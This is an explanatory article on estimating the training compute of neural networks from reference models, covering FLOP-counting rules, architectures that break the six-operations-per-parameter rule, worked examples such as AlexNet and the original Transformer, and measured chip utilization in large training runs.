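# Estimating the training compute of deep learning tasks from reference models

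## What training compute is and what a reference model supplies

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a neural network. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for decimals, so a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train (a one followed by 25 zeros) has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangers and reporting serious incidents.

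Researchers and regulators care about training compute because models with more of it have generally been more capable, and because a developer can calculate it before releasing the model. Outsiders usually can't look it up. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that it is unusual for developers to report the figure. Some of the training runs people ask about also haven't happened yet. People therefore estimate training compute, often using a reference model, which is a model whose compute, speed or learning curve they already know. The model whose compute they want to estimate is the target model.

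A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. During training, the computer feeds the network one example after another. An example is a picture for an image classifier and a token, usually a word or part of one, for a language model, whose task is to predict the next token. In the forward pass, the computer runs the calculation from input to output, and the loss measures how far off the output was. In the backward pass, it works back through the network to find how each parameter should change to reduce the loss. It then adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process with new examples.

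Developers use the loss to steer training. They can also use the loss from pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, to forecast how strong the model will be after that stage, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper describes this loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. A learning curve records the loss as it falls over the course of the training examples.

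### The two identities

Every estimate in this field leans on at least one of two identities. The first counts the work:

training compute = operations per example × examples processed

Operations per example covers both passes, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Examples processed includes repeats, so ten trips through a million pictures make ten million examples. (For language models this identity shrinks to a rule of thumb, about six operations per parameter per token.)

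The second identity starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. It depends on the number format, since a chip typically processes 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones. No real run sustains that speed, because chips have to wait for data to arrive from memory and, when they share a model, for one another. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run uses for operations the model needs. Some training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them in the backward pass. The first identity doesn't count this extra work, so the two identities agree only if utilization leaves it out too.

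Estimating compute this way goes back to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that later writers usually cite as *AI and Compute*. Amodei and Hernandez counted operations when a paper gave enough detail and otherwise used chip time, aiming to be within a factor of two or three. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) applied the same two methods to a much larger set of 123 systems. They explained the methods step by step in a companion guide, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Their collection became the public database of the research organisation Epoch AI, which now holds more than 3,500 models. According to the database's documentation, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, staff still count operations where they can and otherwise use chip time. They have added a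 third method, based on benchmark scores, for models whose makers disclose almost nothing.

AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, illustrates both identities. By OpenAI's count, one forward pass takes 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps. Doubling that converts it to FLOP, and tripling the result includes the backward pass. Multiplying by the 1.2 million training images and the 90 times each was used gives a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlexNet's developers reported training for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At 33 percent utilization, the second identity gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, within about 7 percent of the first result.

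The close match is slightly lucky, because the same two calculations gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days for a project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a good design (one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). Amodei and Hernandez also didn't measure the 33 percent figure. They based it on their experience with other training runs, so even this simple calculation relies on reference models.

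The European Commission (2025) sets out both identities in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, who may use any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. In one worked example, a developer reports that training a language model took 370,000 H100 hours. The Commission assumes a utilization of 50 percent, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the true utilization were 30 percent, which is well within the normal range, the result would be 40 percent lower, outside the allowed margin. A developer can meet the standard using its own logs, but an outsider relying on a utilization figure taken from elsewhere often can't.

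Both identities leave open which operations count as "training". Epoch AI recommends counting pretraining and the final run but leaving out the trial runs in which researchers tweak the design. For models that may cross the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission excludes failed experiments and safety tests. Anyone who scales up from a reference model therefore has to check what its published figure includes. Scaling up the compute of a final run gives an estimate for another final run, not for the compute used by the whole project.

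### What the estimate borrows

An estimator can take up to three quantities from a reference model: the operations per example, the utilization, and the number of examples it takes to reach a given level of performance. To see where the first and last go, write the first identity once for the target and once for the reference, and divide:

target compute = reference compute × (target's operations per example ÷ reference's) × (target's examples ÷ reference's)

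The formula is exact, but the numbers people put into it are estimates. The first ratio is one if the target has the same architecture and size as the reference, and the second is one if it trained on the same amount of data. Utilization matters when the reference's own compute was calculated from chip time, or when the estimator knows the target's chips and training time and needs only a utilization figure to complete the second identity.

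OpenAI's 2018 list contains an estimate of this kind for Google's neural translation system. It starts from a nine-day run on 96 chips, which used about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it processed between 10 and 100 times as many examples. Amodei and Hernandez took the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days. This calculation implicitly assumes that both versions used the same number of operations per example. The ratio of examples could be off by a factor of about three in either direction, which would put the compute estimate off by the same factor.

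Errors in the ratios multiply. In a hypothetical case, a reference model took 10²² FLOP to train, and an analyst believes that the target performs three times as many operations per example and processed five times as many examples. The estimate is then 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the true ratios are six and ten, the true figure is 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so two twofold errors have produced a fourfold one. If the true ratios are six and two and a half, the errors cancel and the estimate is correct by chance.

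Usually the result falls somewhere in between, and we can estimate where by taking logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition. In base ten, a factor of two becomes 0.30. When errors are independent, their typical sizes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so two typical errors of 0.30 give 0.43, which is a factor of 2.7. If the reference's own compute is also uncertain by a factor of two, the combined error is typically a factor of 3.3, and at worst a factor of eight.

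In this arithmetic, the largest error dominates. If one ratio is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other by a factor of 2, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 11, so removing the smaller uncertainty barely improves the estimate. The arithmetic also assumes that the errors are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. For example, an analyst might guess the target model's size and then assume that its developer chose the amount of data in proportion to that size. Both ratios then depend on the same guess, so their errors can't cancel, and a guess that is off by a factor of two puts the compute estimate off by a factor of four.

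Sevilla and colleagues allowed for an error of a factor of two in either direction on each estimate. They chose that range because it matched the gaps they found when they estimated the same model by both methods. In Epoch AI's published comparison, the largest gap was a factor of 1.7. This is decent evidence, but it comes from the easy cases, because nobody can run both methods unless the developer has disclosed the architecture, the data, the chips and the training time. The two methods can also agree and still be wrong if they share a mistake, such as omitting a stage of training that the paper never mentioned.

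Epoch AI's database now uses wider bands, each meant to contain the true value 90% of the time: a factor of 3 for "Confident" records, 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Uncertainties also compound, so the product of two independent inputs that are each accurate to within a factor of 3 is accurate only to within a factor of about 5.

### Past runs, planned runs and tasks nobody has trained for

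People ask for training compute in three quite different situations, and the borrowed quantity that deserves suspicion changes from one to the next.

Once a training run is finished, the estimator doesn't have to predict how many examples the model needed. If the developer disclosed the architecture and the data, the estimator can count the operations. If the developer disclosed only the chips and the time, utilization is the least certain input. OpenAI reported that training its largest Image GPT model took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 30 percent and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 40 percent, the guide's default for networks other than language models, the answer would be 1.1 × 10²². That error is tolerable. Because utilization can't exceed 100 percent, a guess of 33 percent is too low by at most a factor of three.

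The larger errors in estimates for past runs come from missing information. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one chip, but the number format was not reported. Epoch AI estimates that this omission alone could change the compute estimate fourfold. For GPT-4, the database relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and the entry is labelled "Speculative".

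For a planned run, a developer that has already chosen the model's size and the amount of data can calculate the compute before training starts, as Erben and colleagues point out, provided that training goes to plan. An estimate from the hardware needs a forecast of utilization, which is the least certain input because the cluster may not perform as its builders expect. An outsider who knows only how many chips a company will have, and for how many months, must make the same forecast with less information. If the developer is aiming for a certain level of performance and hasn't yet settled on a model size, the least certain input is the number of examples. It has to come from a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller runs, applied at a scale where nobody has yet checked it.

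Training compute is hardest to estimate for a task on which nobody has trained a system. Chips and utilization hardly matter here. A designer can sketch a network and count its operations per example, but there is no learning curve for the task, so someone has to take the number of examples from another task and argue that the two tasks are alike.

Sevilla and colleagues give one reason for caution about that argument. They expected different fields to follow different scaling laws, and looked at how training compute had grown in each. It doubled steadily in vision and language, about every six months in vision and every five in language. They found no consistent trend for the 13 game-playing systems in their data, and the uncertainty was so wide that they couldn't rule out a decline. They suggest that each game may in effect be a separate field with its own scaling law. But they also suggest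 that 13 systems may be too few, or that researchers never pursued games as systematically as language, so the evidence is only suggestive. If each game does have its own scaling law, a learning curve from chess may be of little use for estimating the compute needed for StarCraft, let alone for a job that no system has tried. Utilization can't exceed 100 percent, but the number of examples has no such limit, so a badly chosen reference task could make the estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand without the arithmetic revealing the mistake.

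## Theory: counting operations from the architecture

The network's design determines the number of operations per example, so an estimator can calculate it without seeing a training run. The arithmetic is simple. Most mistakes come from taking a shortcut that works for one kind of network and applying it to another.

### The forward and backward passes

A network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the weights are parameters. A layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M connections. For each connection, the computer multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP. The forward pass through the layer therefore takes about 2 × N × M FLOP. The layer also adds a constant to each output and applies a simple function to it, but these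 steps add little to the total because they take only a couple of FLOP per output, and there are far fewer outputs than connections.

At each layer, the backward pass calculates how the loss depends on the weights, in order to adjust them. It also calculates how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, in order to provide the error signal for the previous layer. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 × N × M FLOP. Training on one example therefore takes as much computation as three forward passes, or six FLOP per connection.

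Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI worked out when the ratio of backward to forward operations departs from 2:1. The ratio is 1:1 in the first layer, because no layer comes before it and the computer can skip the error signal for its inputs. Adjusting the weights in plain gradient descent adds two FLOP per weight, but only once per batch, the group of examples the computer processes between adjustments. For a fully connected layer, the adjustment takes as many operations as the layer's forward pass if the batch is a single example, and a hundredth as many per example if the batch has 100. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, use each weight many times per example, so the adjustment adds little at any batch size.

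| Layers that do most of the work | Large batches, or heavy convolutional layers | Small batches and no heavy convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| Later layers | 2:1 | 3:1 |

Hobbhahn and Sevilla checked these ratios on small networks with a profiler, a tool that counts operations as a program runs, though theirs miscounted some operations. One network had 99.9 percent of its weights in the first layer, and its ratio fell towards 1:1 as they enlarged the batches. Another had almost all its weights in later layers, and its ratio fell from near 3:1 towards 2:1.

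Large modern networks have many layers and train on large batches, so a backward-to-forward ratio of 2:1 is a good default. Adam, a more elaborate method of adjusting weights, takes about 18 FLOP per weight instead of two, but with a batch of 25,000 tokens, the forward and backward passes take 150,000 FLOP per weight. Choosing the wrong ratio causes only a limited error, because training takes as much compute as two to four forward passes per example. Assuming three is therefore at most 50 percent too high or 25 percent too low.

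### Six operations per parameter per token

Almost all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and pass it through a stack of identical layers. The length of that list is the model's width. In each layer, the attention part lets a token take in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations in terms of the width d and the number of layers L. Attention uses four weight matrices of size d × d. The feed-forward part usually expands the list to four times its length and shrinks it again, which takes another 8d² weights. The whole stack therefore has about 12Ld² parameters. Each one takes part in a single multiply-and-add step per token in the forward pass, so the forward pass takes 24Ld²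 FLOP per token, and training takes 72Ld². That gives the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The European Commission applies this rule to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Published formulas don't always include the factor of six. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) uses 12Ld² plus an attention term to represent compute per token. The omission doesn't affect the paper's results, because it fits a curve to measured energy and the fit absorbs any constant factor. Reading the formula as a FLOP count would give an answer about six times too low.

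### Architectures that break the rule

The rule works when each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and when there are few other operations. Several common designs violate one of these conditions.

Shared weights make the rule undercount operations. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and applies the same weights at each position. If a filter visits 40,000 positions, each weight is used in 40,000 multiply-and-add steps per image. Counting connections instead of parameters gives the right count, because each use of a weight is a separate connection.

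A recurrent network runs the same layer on each element of a sequence, so its total operation count is the count for one step multiplied by the sequence length. Some recent language models also reuse layers within a single token, passing it through the same block several times. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares an ordinary 20-layer transformer with looped models that also run 20 layers per token but store fewer. The looped models have about 61, 41 and 31 percent of the ordinary model's parameters when they run the block two, four and eight times, respectively. They also do a little extra work at the start of each loop. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens therefore underestimates their training compute by factors of about 1.7, 2.5 and 3.5.

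Simply multiplying the looped parameters by the number of loops can overshoot. To save work, developers often run the backward pass through only the last few loops, and a loop without a backward pass costs two FLOP per parameter instead of six. *Parcae* (2026) therefore counts the two kinds separately. If a block runs 20 times and the backward pass covers the last four, each of its parameters costs 16 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 56 FLOP per token. The ordinary rule would give 6, and treating all 20 loops alike would give 120. (The same distinction matters in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its attempts using forward passes alone.)

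Embeddings can make the estimate too high or too low. A language model starts by looking up each token in a table that holds one list of numbers per vocabulary entry. These numbers are parameters, but looking them up takes no arithmetic. At the output, the model scores every vocabulary entry as a possible next token by multiplying by a matrix of the same size, which does take arithmetic. Some models use one matrix for both purposes, and others use two.

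A small transformer with 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 entries has 85 million parameters in its layers and 39 million in each vocabulary matrix. The correct count includes the layers and one vocabulary matrix. The result is 31 percent too low if both matrices are left out and 31 percent too high if both are included. In a transformer with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a vocabulary matrix adds less than half a percent.

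Differences in how studies count compute have confused comparisons between scaling laws. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them in the later Chinchilla study. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cites evidence that ignoring embeddings biases estimates for small models and is one of the main reasons the two studies got different exponents. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same training runs with three ways of counting compute and got exponents from 0.065 to 0.074. Anyone who borrows a scaling law therefore has to count compute the same way it was counted for the original fit.

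**Attention over long inputs** makes the rule undercount. Within each layer, the model compares each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text it processes at once, and these comparisons use no parameters. For a context of S tokens, computing the comparison scores takes 2Sd FLOP per token per layer, and combining information according to those scores takes another 2Sd. Most language models compare each token only with earlier ones, which halves the work on average. *CWM* (2025), a paper about a code-writing model, derives that attention then adds 6SdL FLOP per token, including the backward pass. Some formulas count every pair of tokens and so give twice as much, which is correct for networks that compare each token with both earlier and later ones.

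Dividing 6SdL by 72Ld² gives S/12d, so the rule is accurate when the width is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. With a width of 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 17 percent to the rule's count. With a context of 131,072 tokens, the true count is 3.7 times what the rule gives. *Pixel-Resolved Long-Context Learning for Turbulence at Exascale* (2025) estimates that training a model with 5 million parameters on sequences of a million tokens takes about as much compute as training a model with 1 billion parameters on sequences of 57,000 tokens, given the same total amount of data. Under the rule, the larger model would take 200 times as much compute as the smaller one.

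The European Commission's guidelines misstate this condition, apparently by accident. A footnote compares a twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width, and practically every language model passes that test. For example, a billion-parameter model with 20 layers and a width of 2,048 passes when trained on million-token inputs, even though attention takes about 40 times as many operations as the rule counts.

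The rule overcounts operations for mixture-of-experts models if the estimator uses the total number of parameters. In these models, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a small router picks only a few of them for each token. The estimator should therefore use the active parameters, those used for a given token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3 at about 38 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, so using the total would make the estimate almost 18 times too high.

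In a mixture-of-experts model, the share of active parameters is larger than the share of experts in use, because every token also passes through the attention matrices and the vocabulary matrix. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of the 128 experts in each layer, or one in 16, but about a tenth of its parameters are active. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) counts the selected experts, the attention and vocabulary matrices, and the router, which scores all 128 experts to choose eight. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of scaling laws for these models, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training publicly shared models, also count only the selected experts. *Hugging Carbon* warns that mixture-of-experts models have system overheads beyond their FLOP. These overheads affect training time and energy use, but not the operation count.

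**Recomputed activations** (intermediate results that a program calculates twice to save memory) don't belong in the count. The European Commission lets developers leave them out, but some published formulas include them. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts a full repeat of the forward pass, so its formula multiplies the forward pass by four and gives eight FLOP per parameter per token. Counting the repeat raises the total by a third. The attention code in *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) repeats only half of its forward pass, so its backward pass takes 2.5 times as many operations as the forward pass.

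### The original Transformer, counted three ways

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. The paper reports enough about the larger of its two main models for others to estimate that model's training compute by several methods. Their estimates range from 7 × 10¹⁸ to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The model has six encoder layers, which read the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which write the translation. Its width is 1,024, and it has 213 million parameters. Training took 300,000 steps, each on about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. A source token passes through only the encoder, and a target token through only the decoder, so a pair of one source and one target token passes through the whole model once. Training processed about 7.5 billion such pairs. Multiplying all 15 billion tokens by all the parameters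 would double the estimate.

Epoch AI's guide counts the operations layer by layer. Each encoder layer and its matching decoder layer together have three attention parts and two feed-forward parts. The guide counts 2.6 million FLOP per token for each attention part and 17 million for each feed-forward part. Six pairs of layers therefore take 250 million FLOP per token, and scoring a vocabulary of 30,000 entries adds 61 million. Tripling the sum to include the backward pass and multiplying by 7.5 billion tokens gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

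This count uses the wrong input size for the attention heads. Each of the model's 16 heads takes all 1,024 numbers that represent a token and reduces them to 64, but the guide uses 64 as the input size. With the correct size, an attention part requires 8.5 million FLOP per token, and the total rises to 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI repeats the example in its database documentation and checks it against the reported number of parameters. The check passes only because two mistakes nearly cancel out. The wrong input size leaves out about 53 million parameters. Counting three separate vocabulary matrices, two for input and one for output, adds 61 million that don't exist, since Vaswani and colleagues state that the model uses a single matrix for all three purposes. The total is close to the reported 213 million even though the count for the attention parts is far too low. The FLOP count remains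 too low because the extra input matrices require no arithmetic.

The rule of thumb gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three percent above the corrected layer count. Most of the remaining difference comes from the vocabulary, which has about 37,000 entries in the English–German model, not 30,000. Using 37,000 entries raises the layer count to 9.7 × 10¹⁸. The part of attention that grows with input length adds only a third of a percent, because the sentences are about 20 tokens long. *Hugging Carbon* uses seven FLOP per parameter instead of six for encoder-decoder models, but the layer count for this model gives 6.02.

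Vaswani and colleagues published a much higher figure, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, without counting operations. They multiplied 3.5 days by eight P100 chips and by 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, their estimate of the speed each chip could sustain in 32-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Tesla P100 datasheet* lists a peak of 10.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the fastest version of the chip, so the estimate implies 90 percent utilization. NVIDIA's *Tesla P100 PCIe datasheet* lists a peak of 9.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the PCIe version, which is less than the estimated sustained speed.

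If the rule's figure of 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is right, each chip sustained about 4.0 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is a utilization of 37 percent for the faster version of the chip and 43 percent for the slower one, both of which are ordinary. The hardware figure is therefore probably too high by a factor of about 2.4, even though it comes from the people who ran the training. Using it as a reference would carry that error into every later estimate.

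### When a wrong formula looks plausible

The mistake in the Transformer example changes the answer by a quarter, but a similar mistake in Epoch AI's other worked example changes it by a factor of 700.

The example is an imaginary network that reads sequences of 20 images, each 400 × 400 pixels with five values per pixel. A convolutional layer applies 16 filters to each image. Each filter covers a 5 × 5 patch and moves two pixels at a time, so it visits 200 × 200 positions. The results feed a recurrent layer (an LSTM) with 256 outputs, followed by a tiny final layer. Training processes 128,000 sequences, or 2.56 million images.

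At each position, a filter multiplies and adds 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 numbers. With 16 filters and 40,000 positions, the convolution has 80 million connections and takes 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP per image. The formula in the Epoch AI guide's table of layers gives the same result. However, the guide's worked example squares the image's height and width instead of the filter's size, which gives 1.02 × 10¹² FLOP per image, 6,400 times too many. A fully connected layer linking each of the 800,000 input values to each of the 640,000 outputs would take exactly that many, so the error amounts to ignoring the small size of the filters.

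The LSTM takes 1.31 × 10⁹ FLOP per image. Adding the correct figure for the convolution brings the total to 1.47 × 10⁹. Tripling this and multiplying by 2.56 million images gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the whole run, compared with 7.9 × 10¹⁸ in the guide.

The error also changes which layer appears to use the most compute. In the guide's count, the convolution accounts for 99.9 percent of the compute, so the guide leaves the LSTM out of the total. The LSTM actually accounts for 89 percent. If someone used this network as a reference and doubled the LSTM's size, the incorrect count would barely change, while the true compute would almost double. The documentation for Epoch AI's database still has the incorrect formula in its table of layers. Counting connections is an easy way to catch this kind of mistake, because the forward pass should take about two FLOP per connection.

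Applying the language-model rule of two FLOP per parameter here would cause a subtler error. The convolution has only 2,000 weights, so the rule gives 4,000 FLOP per image, which is too low by a factor of 40,000. The total would be only 11 percent too low, because the LSTM accounts for most of it and uses each of its weights once per image. In a network made mostly of convolutions, the total would be far too low.

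### Operations and results

A correct operation count gives the size of a training run but not its outcome. "Attention Is All You Need" lists the same 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for an English–German model and an English–French one, because both trained for 300,000 steps on batches of the same size. The German data contained 4.5 million sentence pairs and the French data 36 million. Assuming 20 tokens per sentence, the first model went through its data about 83 times and the second about 10 times. Each pass over a sentence adds the same number of operations, although the model probably learns much less from later passes.

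Extra operations may also bring no improvement. In an experiment reported in *Parcae*, small looped models trained on 10 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.453 when they ran their repeated block eight times on average, and 2.458 when they ran it 32 times. Training with 32 repetitions took at least twice as many operations in that block. The difference in loss is small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that the additional compute helped.

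An estimator also can't determine from the architecture how many examples a different task would need. Vaswani and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, as wide as their large translation model, to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences. It scored 91.3 out of 100 after training on about 40,000 sentences, and 92.7 when they used larger collections with about 17 million. Before either run, an estimator could have counted the operations per token to within a few percent, but could not have used that count to predict either score or how many sentences it would take to reach 95.

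## Measurement: running a reference model on real hardware

Developers often report which chips they used and how long training took, but not enough about the model for anyone to count its operations. An estimator then needs a utilization figure to turn chip-hours into FLOP, and can get one by running a reference model on the same kind of chip. A few minutes are enough, because every training step repeats nearly the same work.

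### Timing a few steps

NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025) is a recipe for such a test. The reference model is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The user runs 50 training steps on made-up data and times the last one, because the speed fluctuates a lot at the beginning.

A cluster of 576 NVIDIA H100 chips takes 17.5 seconds per step, and each step processes 252 sequences of 8,192 tokens. NVIDIA's layer-by-layer formula gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per sequence, or 5.5 × 10¹⁸ per step. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format, so at peak speed the 576 chips would perform 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the same time. Utilization is the ratio of the formula's FLOP per step to this peak figure, or 55 percent.

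The estimator can then apply this figure to a target. If a developer reports 100,000 H100-hours, the estimate is

100,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.55 ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

The full model needs at least 576 H100s, which few outsiders have. NVIDIA therefore provides cut-down versions, the smallest of which keeps 7 of the 126 layers and runs on 32 chips. Its utilization is 58 percent, compared with 54 percent for the full model on 2,304 chips. The gap is small, but NVIDIA calls the cut-down versions unrealistic and, to avoid misleading anyone, gives no training times for them.

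### What profilers miscount

NVIDIA counts operations with a formula. The alternative is to use a profiler.

Hobbhahn tested this approach on 13 image classifiers, including AlexNet and several versions of ResNet and VGG. Each ran on a single P100 GPU in Google's Colab cloud service. Hobbhahn used four software tools to count operations in the forward pass, and a fifth, which relied on NVIDIA's Nsight Systems profiler, to count them in both the forward and backward passes.

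The four forward-pass tools nearly always agreed, but the fifth tool, a profiler, was unreliable. It missed some operations entirely and counted others several times, in one case recording the same VGG13 operation 16 times. A batch of 64 images should take 64 times as many operations as one image, but for some networks the profiler's counts didn't grow in proportion. Hobbhahn deleted the duplicates but couldn't restore the missing operations.

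Most networks had a utilization between 30 and 75 percent with full batches, and a much lower one with a single image. The corrected profiler counts were often similar to those from a simpler method, which triples the forward-pass count from a tool called fvcore to include the backward pass. This method avoids the faulty backward counts, and researchers still use it. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025), for example, triples fvcore's counts to approximate the training compute of several modified transformers.

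The fvcore library counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while NVIDIA counts two when it states a chip's peak speed. An estimator who doesn't double fvcore's count gets half the true utilization, and therefore half the true compute for every target.

Hobbhahn did not double the counts because he assumed that the training software had switched to 16-bit numbers, which would double the chip's peak speed and cancel the discrepancy. If the networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic instead, every utilization figure would double. The highest would reach 150 percent, which is possible only if the software used shortcuts that need fewer operations than the tools count. The 30–75 percent range therefore depends on the 16-bit assumption, which may well be right.

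MobileNet and EfficientNet had a measured utilization of around 4 percent. It is more likely that these networks really do run slowly for the number of operations they need than that the profiler miscounted one type of layer, as Hobbhahn suspected. Their utilization was also low with the fvcore method, which doesn't use that profiler's counts. Their designers kept the operation count low by using filters that do very little arithmetic on each number they load, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. If this explanation is correct, applying ResNet's measured utilization to MobileNet would overestimate the training compute by a factor of roughly ten.

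The estimate also depends on how the estimator measures time. Hobbhahn recorded GPU time instead of elapsed time, which may have left out some overhead that a developer's chip-hours normally include. Profiling slows the program, so NVIDIA tells users to time and profile the model in separate runs.

### Utilization in large training runs

A large language model doesn't fit on one chip, and its developers may spread it over thousands. Epoch AI's guide lists the utilization figures available in the early 2020s: 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3, 39 percent for Google's GShard and 56.5 percent for Google's LaMDA. It also cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, in which she guessed 25 percent for large projects that try to optimize and 10 percent for those that don't try hard. Epoch AI settled on a default of 30 percent for language models.

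The highest figures need checking before reuse. The guide lists 43 to 52 percent for the Megatron-LM experiments by NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft, but the Megatron-LM formula includes the repeated forward pass. Without it, the range is 32 to 39 percent.

More recent figures are similar. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, depending on the stage of training. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured 39 percent for a model built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both figures describe speed while training is running.

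Utilization can also be estimated from total chip-hours. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's documentation, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Meta puts the training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches six operations per parameter per token for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Overall utilization was therefore about 35 percent.

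The same calculation gives a lower figure for Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, two later mixture-of-experts models from Meta with 17 billion active parameters each. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout, about 22 trillion for Maverick, and 7.38 million H100-hours combined. The rule of thumb gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the two models, or 24 percent of peak.

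| Training run | Chips | Share of BF16 peak | Time included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's test | 576 to 2,304 H100s | 54–55% | One step |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's run | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | Training under way |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's run | Up to 16,384 H100s | 35% | All reported chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39% | Training under way |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | H100s | 24% | All reported chip-hours |

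Meta's run was surprisingly slow per chip compared with NVIDIA's test of the same model on the same type of chip. At the speed NVIDIA measured on 2,304 chips, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would take 21.4 million chip-hours, but Meta used 44 percent more. Applying NVIDIA's measured speed to Meta's chip-hours would therefore overestimate the training compute by 44 percent.

Interruptions explain part of the gap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of faulty hardware. Useful training took up just over 90 percent of the elapsed time. Meta's batches also had fewer sequences per chip, with one for every eight of its 16,384 chips, compared with three and a half for every eight of NVIDIA's. NVIDIA also used newer software, and Meta's total may include some work after pretraining.

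### Why utilization varies

A chip can't process numbers until they arrive from memory. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates how many operations one version of the H100 must perform per byte loaded to run at its peak speed. The peak is 835 trillion FLOP/s and the memory delivers 3.9 trillion bytes per second, so the chip must perform about 214 operations per byte. A BF16 parameter takes up two bytes, and the forward pass uses it for two operations per token, so the chip needs to process at least 214 tokens each time it loads a parameter.

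Training batches are usually large enough that the big matrix multiplications can run at close to full speed. Other steps, such as rescaling a layer's outputs, perform only a few operations on each number, however large the batch. They add almost nothing to the operation count but still take time.

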